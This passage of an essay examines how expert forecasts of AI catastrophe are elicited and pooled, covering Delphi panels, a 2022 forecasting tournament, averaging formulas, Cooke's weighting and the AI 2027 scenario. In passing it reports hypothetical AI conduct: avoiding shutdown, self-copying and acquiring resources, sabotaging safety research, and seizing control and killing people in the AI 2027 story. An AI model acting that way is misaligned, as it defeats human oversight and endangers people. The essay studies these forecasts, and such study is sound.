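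Later reviewers had more experiments to draw on. Fred Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. He concluded that it was extremely efficient at producing consensus, but mainly through pressure to conform. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, were more favourable. They reported that Delphi groups beat the simple pooling of separate answers in twelve studies and lost in two, and beat ordinary discussion groups in five and lost in one. They found no clear sign that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

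These conclusions conflict less than they seem, because conformity can improve accuracy when those who conform are furthest from the truth, as they were among Dalkey's students. Most of the experiments in these reviews also used students, and questions that researchers could soon score. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright had found that people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. This result is more favorable to sharing reasons than Dalkey's, and it suggests that panelists may learn more from reasons even when their forecasts converge less.

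### Four months of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave participants the best chance to persuade one another with reasons. Hadshar reports that they worked through four stages from June to October. They forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read what another team had written before settling their forecasts. This format kept Delphi's rounds and feedback but brought back the open discussion that RAND had avoided.

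The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. They also gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to persuade others as well as to be right.

The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction were still far apart at the end:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
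|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the top fifth of reciprocal scores | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts with the top fifth of reciprocal scores | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, concluded in 2025 that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's views. The relative gap between the groups was largest for 2030, for which the experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters'.

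Superforecasters predicted the experts' opinions about as well as the experts themselves did, so ignorance of the other side's opinions does not explain the disagreement. Both sides had also heard the arguments. Teams wrote that killing everyone would be a logistical nightmare, that millions of people live in places not worth attacking, and that humans would fight back. They also wrote that an AI system might need to succeed only once, and might act early to avoid being switched off.

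Karger and colleagues suspected that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. Their explanation is plausible, but reasonable people would also keep disagreeing if they started with different beliefs and had very little evidence.

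The low estimates among people with high reciprocal scores are weak evidence for the superforecasters' view. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among about 20 experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. This supposition apparently changed the forecasts more than months of argument had. But the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so disagreement about when such AI would arrive again explained only a little of the gap.

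The two sides were also asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers on preventing catastrophes. Both gave AI the largest share, even though their probability estimates differed by a factor of eight.

### Putting sceptics and the worried together

In 2023 the institute tried a more direct approach, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025). They recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The two sides worked together to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

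Afterwards, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would report that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

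When the same people considered the next thousand years, the gap almost disappeared. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Many of the sceptics therefore thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected events to move slowly and wanted stronger evidence before believing in a disaster within decades. A Delphi panel would have reported two distant medians for 2100 and might never have asked about the longer period, on which the two sides nearly agreed.

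The participants had time, money and each other's best arguments, and they still did not converge, so a lack of these does not explain their disagreement. The remaining explanation is that they started from different assumptions, and no available evidence can settle which are right. The researchers who took part had all volunteered, though, and 22 people is a small group.

### A Delphi panel on 24 AI risks

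The largest recent use of RAND's own method on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and each expert rated only those on which they claimed expertise.

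For each risk, an expert divided 100% among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. The published figures are averages across the experts:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
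|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is much less alarming than it sounds, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or less measurable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005. Some panelists also took the definition to include losses from more than one event. One expert on discrimination wrote about the difficulty of keeping losses under $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years.

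By contrast, the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths. The median probability of AI causing one by 2030 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among experts. Those figures are compatible with the Delphi panel's 21.5% because the events being forecast are so different.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. The specialists they chose had no forecasting record, and some had nominated themselves, perhaps because they were worried. About 79% came from Europe or North America. The severity scale equates harms that may not be equal, and it jumps from $10 billion to $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss had no level. Experts may also have imagined different safeguards, the same problem RAND's war panel had in 1964. Saeri and colleagues add that the 10% line is only a reference point, and that small changes to the scale could push some risks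 across it.

The paper also warns against adding the risks together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But one disaster could count under several headings, such as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, so the true figure could be far lower. The paper calls the percentages summaries of expert belief, but on the project's website, the headline for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, before the page explains that this is what experts judged. Sackman complained about presenting expert opinion this way.

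The feedback was more detailed than any RAND sent out. Experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, along with anonymous comments that the organisers had summarised with an AI model. Some experts clearly read the comments, since one objected that other panellists underestimated how often users deliberately provoke toxic output, and another dismissed a common argument about biased data as hand-waving. A summary can steer a whole panel, whether a person or an AI writes it, but here experts could check it against the original comments, which appeared underneath.

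For each risk, experts had to give two probability distributions, 14 ratings of how vulnerable and how responsible different groups were, and 14 ratings of industries. The average expert claimed expertise in more than eight risks, and rating them all would take about 250 judgements. Even at 30 seconds each, the time that suited Dalkey's students, this would take two hours. To reduce the burden, the organisers filled in people's earlier answers in the later rounds, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

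A Delphi study should show whether ratings changed between rounds, but Saeri and colleagues publish only one set of results. They counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if most experts chose the median on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. This shows how much the experts agreed at the end, but they may have agreed just as much at the start. The experts disagreed sharply about the probabilities of catastrophe, and the organisers set no test of consensus for these.

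The data are public, so someone could compare the probabilities across rounds. If they barely changed, a single survey would have produced much the same figures. Those figures could still be right, and their stability might even show that the experts had considered views, but the filled-in answers would explain it equally well. If the estimates narrowed, it would matter who had moved. If experts moved inwards from both sides, that would look like Dalkey's students following the median. If the whole panel shifted after someone raised a new fact, that would be better evidence of learning. The comparison would also need to check the views of the 58 people who left before the end, because if they held the most extreme ones, the spread would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

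## Combining many answers into one number

To publish one estimate from a survey or Delphi panel, the organisers must pool the respondents' answers with a formula, and the choice of formula can change the result as much as the wording of the question. If five experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 13%.

### Three averages of the same five answers

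The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, 66.1 / 5, or 13.2%.

A third formula averages odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product:

0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1 = 0.000000059

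The fifth root is 0.0358. Dividing that by 1.0358 turns the odds back into a probability, 3.5%.

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Without the expert at 50% | 3% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Without the expert at 0.1% | 7.5% | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Expert at 0.1% says 0.0001% instead | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |

The five estimates add up to 66.1 percentage points, and 50 of those come from one expert, so removing that expert's answer cuts the mean by more than two thirds. Low answers hardly affect the mean. If the most sceptical expert cut their estimate a thousandfold, the mean would stay at 13.2%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to about a quarter of its value. If that expert answered 0%, the geometric mean would be 0% whatever the other four answered.

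### What the median guarantees

Dalkey argued for using the median because it is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. If the true answer is above the median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far from the truth, and if it is below, the same is true of everyone at or above. So someone who doesn't know which experts are more accurate does no worse, on this measure, by taking the median than by picking one expert at random. Dalkey called this "a very weak statement". If the true probability in the example were one in a million, the median would still be closer than the experts who said 10% and 50%, but it would be 50,000 times too high.

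He added that when the truth lies within the range of answers, the median is usually closer to it than more than half the panel. That condition holds for most almanac questions but not for forecasts of single events, where the outcome is either 0% or 100% and so can't lie between two experts' answers. In that case, the median is closer to the outcome than the half of the panel on one side of it and farther away than the other half.

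*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the median was more accurate than the answers below 60% and less accurate than those above it.

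Dalkey also noted that the mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individuals. Suppose the five figures were estimates of the share of a country's factories that use robots, and the true share was 10%. The experts would be off by 12.8 points on average, but their mean by only 3.2, because the guesses that were too low would partly offset the one that was far too high. If the true share were zero, everyone would have guessed too high, and the mean would be off by 13.2 points, the same as the average expert.

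### Errors that don't cancel

Dalkey also valued groups for their reliability. In his experiments, two groups agreed more closely the larger they were, and the average error was still falling in groups of 29. But two large panels of people with the same training will also agree on their shared mistakes.

Suppose every expert's error has the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error of *n* experts is

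σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*)

If the experts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of a hundred answers has a typical error one tenth the size of a single expert's. If ρ is 0.25, the typical error of that average is about half that of a single expert, and adding thousands more experts barely reduces it. At that correlation, the average answer of the 2,778 researchers in Grace's 2023 survey would be slightly less accurate than the average of four independent researchers.

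Nobody knows the correlation ρ for estimates of AI catastrophe, because measuring it requires known outcomes, but there are good reasons to think it is well above zero. Many people who worry about AI have read the same few authors, and many who don't worry have worked in the same university departments. Superforecasters often discuss questions with each other, and everyone who answers a survey sees the same scale. Delphi feedback raises the correlation further.

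The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of near-term forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, which means many of their errors cancelled out. But superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Any average lies between the lowest and highest answers, so it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction.

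In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate how much AI helps cyber criminals, because human specialists were scarce. They gave the model five detailed expert profiles, such as a "Red Team Operator" who tests companies' defences, and took the mean of the five answers. Averaging should remove some of the random variation, but not the model's underlying errors, since the same model wrote all five answers. Its estimates closely followed those of only one of two groups of human experts.

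### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians call a weighted mean of probabilities a linear opinion pool. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For expert *i* with probability *pᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, where the weights add up to 1:

- linear: *P* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*
- logarithmic: *P* / (1 − *P*) = Π (*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*))^*wᵢ*

With equal weights, these give the 13.2% and 3.5% above. Which one fits depends on what you think the experts' disagreement means. If you think exactly one of the five experts has the right probability, and have no idea which, your probability should be 13.2%. If you think all five estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence, some too high and some too low, the logarithmic pool is more natural.

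In the 1960s Albert Madansky, who had worked on the nuclear accident memorandum, proposed in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* that a rational group should look to an outsider like a single Bayesian. Whether it does can depend on the choice of pool. If new evidence appears and all five experts agree that it triples the odds of catastrophe, the logarithmic pool gives 9.7% whether the organisers pool before or after the experts update. The linear pool gives 31% if they pool first and 23% if the experts update first. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), proved that under certain conditions only the logarithmic pool gives the same result in either order. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, in *Groupthink* (2014), extended the betting argument for coherent beliefs to groups, and also recommended that a group's probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

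The logarithmic pool has inconsistencies of its own, and Dalkey concluded that every formula must. Say one expert gives an 80% chance of very capable AI and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, which makes 40% overall. Another says 20% and 10%, which makes 2%. The mean of their overall figures is 21%. The means of their separate answers are 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%. In RAND's *An Impossibility Theorem for Group Probability Functions*, Dalkey argued that no formula can combine probabilities and keep all such calculations consistent. (Copying one expert would, but that isn't pooling.)

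*On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, published in 1981, argued in response that the theorem unreasonably assumes the group's estimate depends only on the experts' numbers, whatever the event. People pooling estimates usually know something about the event and where the experts got their information.

### Pushing the pool away from 50%

The right combined estimate can depend heavily on whether the experts have separate evidence. Suppose five inspectors start out thinking a bridge is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Each examines a different part and concludes that the bridge has a 20% chance of being unsafe, or odds of one to four. Every average of their answers is 20%. But each has found separate evidence that cuts the odds to a quarter, so together their evidence should cut the odds to one to 1,024, a chance of about 0.1%. If all five had read the same inspection report,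 20% would be right.

Extremizing is a compromise between these cases. It multiplies the logarithm of the pooled odds by a factor above 1, which moves the forecast away from 50%. *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives such a rule and notes that a factor of about 1.73 is close to one that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found. With a factor of 1.73, the example's 3.5% becomes 0.3%.

Extremizing helps when forecasters have separate information and are too cautious. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared formulas on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics. An extremized geometric mean of odds got the best Brier score. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, however, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The plain mean did worst of the simple formulas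 on both scores, but giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of formula.

For AI catastrophe, extremizing has two problems. Most of the evidence is public, so the experts largely share the same information, which weakens the case for extremizing. The rule also assumes that they started from 50%, which is reasonable for a close election but strange for human extinction. If they started from 1%, their pooled 3.5% is a move upwards, and the same factor of 1.73 should raise it further, to 8.3%, which is 27 times the result from a 50% starting point.

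### Cooke's test questions

Every formula so far gives the five experts equal weight. RAND's first studies of prediction had found that people who scored well on a general knowledge test predicted slightly better, but Dalkey reported that the advantage mostly disappeared once their estimates were combined. An easier way to weight experts is to use their own ratings of their expertise. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), on the risk of attacks on software, does this in a linear pool, though it notes that arithmetic on such ratings isn't valid. Dalkey's experiments had also found that self-ratings were a poor guide to an individual's accuracy.

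In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke, then at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a more demanding method that he called the classical model. *Expert Elicitation* explains that experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers can be checked. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

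If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the four intervals around these values in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call these proportions *pᵢ*, and call the expert's actual proportions over *N* questions *sᵢ*. The gap between them is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes this score as a p-value. The information score, *K*, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *K*, except that experts whose *C* falls below a cut-off get no weight.

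A made-up example from TU Delft has three experts and five questions:

| Expert | True answers inside the 5–95% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

Expert A's narrow ranges always miss the true value, so A gets almost no weight, compared with a third under equal weighting. Expert C misses more often than B but gets more weight because C's ranges are much narrower. Five questions are too few to tell whether C is overconfident or unlucky, and real studies usually have ten or more. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding.

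By 2006 Cooke and colleagues had collected 45 professional studies that used the model, and performance weights generally looked better than equal ones. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that the studies tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. He checked 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights from the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in nine or more 21% of the time.

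Cooke replied that leaving out single questions is unfair to his method, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the pool has to predict that question. In a later test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of each study's questions and scored the pool on the rest. They repeated this for every possible choice of the 80%. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

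That is good evidence for performance weights, although the pool was scored by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights. The newer studies also suggest that most of the benefit comes from a simpler step, averaging the experts' whole distributions instead of their medians. Doing this with equal weights improved predictions by 29%, and performance weights raised the improvement to 43%.

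### What could test an AI panel

Calibration questions could cover benchmark scores, companies' revenue and counts of AI incidents. But in the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting them by accuracy would, on average, barely change the pooled estimate. A small panel's estimate could still change a lot, because Cooke's method often gives one or two people nearly all the weight, but the change would be mostly due to chance.

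Questions closer to the subject might work better for particular kinds of harm. Murray and colleagues' risk models use the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do, and some of these will have measurable values within a year or two. The team also had its language model predict how long people had taken to solve problems in hacking contests, where organisers record the times. Human experts could answer the same questions, and their accuracy could determine their weights.

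Calibration questions would add to a heavy workload for experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study, relied on what it calls a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. A single ransomware model needed 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons, not counting any calibration questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration against real outcomes as unresolved and notes that even human expert groups diverge. Nobody has calibration questions for the last steps of a catastrophe, such as whether people could regain control of an AI system that resisted them.

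### The formulas AI studies use

None of the well-known AI surveys and panels weights experts by their test scores. Metaculus publishes a median that favours recent forecasts. The others use medians or means, and sometimes both:

| Study | Formula | Headline | With another formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, dates | Mean of probabilities for each year | Every task: 50% by 2047 | Median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones |
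| Grace and colleagues, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | Median, with the mean alongside | 5% | Mean: 14.4% |
| 2022 tournament, AI extinction | Median of each group | 0.38% and 3% | For everyone together, the mean yearly risk is 22 times the geometric mean |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, scenarios for 2030 | Mean | "Rapid" scenario: 23% | Medians need not add up to 100% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Mean | 21.5% | Lower if a few high answers raise the mean |

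The continuing panel has a good reason for switching from medians to means when people divide 100% among scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

A few extreme answers can make the mean useless for pooling dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers of the 2023 survey. Asked how long it would take for full automation of labour to become 50% likely, the median researcher said 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 784,000. The geometric mean of odds didn't work for pooling probabilities either, because in nearly every year some researchers' fitted probabilities were practically 0% or 100%. Limiting the probabilities to a narrower range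 makes the formula work, but the result depends on the limits chosen. The survey's published mean is roughly what the geometric mean of odds gives if every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%.

The 2022 tournament had the same problem. Seven of its 163 forecasts of AI extinction were exactly zero, which would make the pooled geometric mean zero. Without them, the pooled estimate of yearly risk is 0.12% by the mean, 0.013% by the median and 0.0055% by the geometric mean of odds.

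The MIT Delphi panel's mean estimate was 21.5%, with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows only how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of expert opinion. A mean above 10% also doesn't show that most experts gave more than 10%. In the five-expert example, the mean is 13.2%, but four of the five experts gave 10% or less.

### One figure or all of them

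Adamczewski mainly recommended publishing the full spread of answers. A quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the average is far from almost everyone's answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* estimates that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in its forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. Dalkey had wondered in a footnote whether a decision-maker should look at the full distribution of answers and at how unsure each respondent was.

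Reporting the camps separately also avoids a problem with combined medians, which depend on how many people the organisers invited from each side. Adding two more sceptics at 0.1% to the five experts would lower the median from 5% to 1%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

An official can fairly object that neither a chart of disagreement nor Lohn's separate measures of evidence and ignorance can settle a decision. Suppose again that a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion, but that the programme to cut the risk by a tenth now costs $40 billion. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 4%. The mean and median of the five experts' estimates are above 4%, and the geometric mean of odds is below it. The official has to fund the programme or not, and will be acting on some pooled figure either way. If the organisers don't provide one, the official may go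 with whichever expert was most memorable.

The median here works like a vote, since it is above 4% exactly when most of the panel would approve the programme. The mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right, so one very worried person can outweigh the other four. Officials may reasonably want either of these, or neither. An official who trusts the two most sceptical experts twice as much as the rest should use 9.6%, and can calculate that from the five answers but not from the median.

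## Scenarios and step-by-step risk models

An official with a pooled estimate of 5% still doesn't know how the catastrophe would happen or where anyone could stop it. Scenario writers try to answer those questions by describing one possible course of events in detail. Risk modellers split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Kahn's imaginary wars

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn described a series of hypothetical wars, ending with a World War VIII set in 1973. He thought officials planned only up to the moment the first bombs fell, and he wanted them to consider what both sides would do next. The word "scenario" reportedly came from Leo Rosten, a RAND consultant who also wrote for Hollywood.

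Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) he argued that a scenario makes the analyst face details that are easy to skip in an abstract argument. He also argued that it can serve as an artificial case history where no real one exists, though he did not claim that scenarios predict the future.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points". A good scenario shows how a situation might come about step by step, and what each participant could do at each step to prevent it. Kahn and Wiener began with a "surprise-free" world in which current trends continued, then varied it to get futures with more cooperation between countries or more disorder. They did not expect the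 surprise-free world to happen, because they thought a third of a century without surprises was very unlikely.

The same book contains the list of 100 likely innovations, of which about 45% came true. People could grade the list because, unlike the scenarios, it contained predictions.

### Shell and the price of oil

Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adapted Kahn's work around 1970. Wack described what they did in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*.

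The planners' first scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties about growth and prices, and managers could not use them. In 1972 the planners started from what was already bound to happen. Wack compared this to heavy monsoon rain at the top of the Ganges valley, which makes a flood downstream certain within days. Some oil-producing countries were already close to earning more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump as much as importers expected. Wack showed managers that oil prices could stay low only if several unlikely things all happened.

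In October 1973, Arab producers cut oil supplies during a war with Israel, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had expected trouble by 1975, when a price agreement was due to run out, but had not foreseen the war. Wack said the scenarios led Shell to slow refinery construction sooner than its rivals did. This account comes mainly from Wack himself, and a single success is weak evidence that the method works.

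Shell's planners used scenarios as exercises in which they wanted managers to ask how a refinery or a tanker would fare in each imagined world, and they did not predict which world was coming. Some writers on AI use scenarios the same way. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios as an aid to decisions rather than as predictions. They range from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid takeoff by systems that improve themselves. The Centre took part of its method from RAND's Delphi method.

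### Detail makes a story convincing

A story comes true only if every event in it happens. Ten events that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all happening. But added detail often makes a story more believable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and people made it about Linda, the fictional bank teller.

Professional forecasters can also judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason, but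 the typical answers (geometric means) were 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, and people judged the scenario by how coherent it was.

Kahn's scenarios therefore made people take a possibility seriously but did little to show how much weight to give it. The danger of giving a scenario too much weight is small if readers see several that contradict one another, as Shell's managers did. It is greater when there is one main scenario and its writers believe it.

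### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known scenario about AI, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, partly to write a promised sequel to his 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. He worked on the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

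The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. RAND played similar games in the 1950s, and the team compares its task to the American military's exercises about Taiwan, but this resemblance doesn't show that the method came from Kahn.

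In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals its best model early in 2027. Later that year someone leaks evidence that the AI has been sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. If the company doesn't slow down, AI systems outperform people at everything by the end of the year, gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it does, it switches to a safer design and things turn out well.

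Lifland discussed the trade-off between detail and likelihood in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, such as the date and whether AI would develop its own goals, but it also forced itself to be specific where it had little idea. Lifland remembered giving something like a 10% or 20% chance to the AI's particular goals in the story.

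Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have worked either. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events.

The team also learned something from writing the scenario, as Kahn would have hoped. They tried for some time to write a happy ending that would hold up even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not find one with believable politics. The happy ending they published depends on luck. Their failure to find a sturdier one tells us something about how they view politics, though others might have managed to write one.

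### The forecasts under the story

Not all of the numerical forecasts published with the story shaped it. The forecasts of computing power came early, and the team used them directly in the story. The forecast of when AI would automate coding came too late to move the story to 2028 or 2029 without rewriting much of it, so it mainly explained the team's reasoning. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's own median for the takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the team kept 2027 in the title.

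In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters they consulted gave 2033. In the story, it arrives in 2027.

One of their two models extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks that would take a person about ten working years, or 20,000 hours. At a steady pace, the horizon would reach that length in 2031, after a little over 16 doublings in about six years.

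But Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would keep getting faster, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. Then the same 16 doublings take only three years and end in 2028. Under this assumption the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the model reaches tasks of unlimited length before 2029. The required length of task then hardly matters, and the forecast depends on one guess about the shape of a curve. (These sums leave out AI's own contribution to research, which brings the dates forward, and the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap, which pushes them back.)

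The model also had mistakes. In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland made changes that moved its median from 2027 to 2029 and the other model's median from 2028 to 2030. The team later found a bug that had made the other model's date about nine months too early. On their revised page, they warn that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that the reports compared an old mode with a new median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. The reporters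 made an error, but a year in a story's title makes that error more likely.

Their medians for the arrival of AGI had in fact moved a great deal:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024, start of the project | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

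The gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 11 years at the start of the project to three at publication. Lifland attributes one of his shifts at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI soon. Dalkey's students also moved towards their group's median, and in both cases it is hard to tell how much of the movement came from learning.

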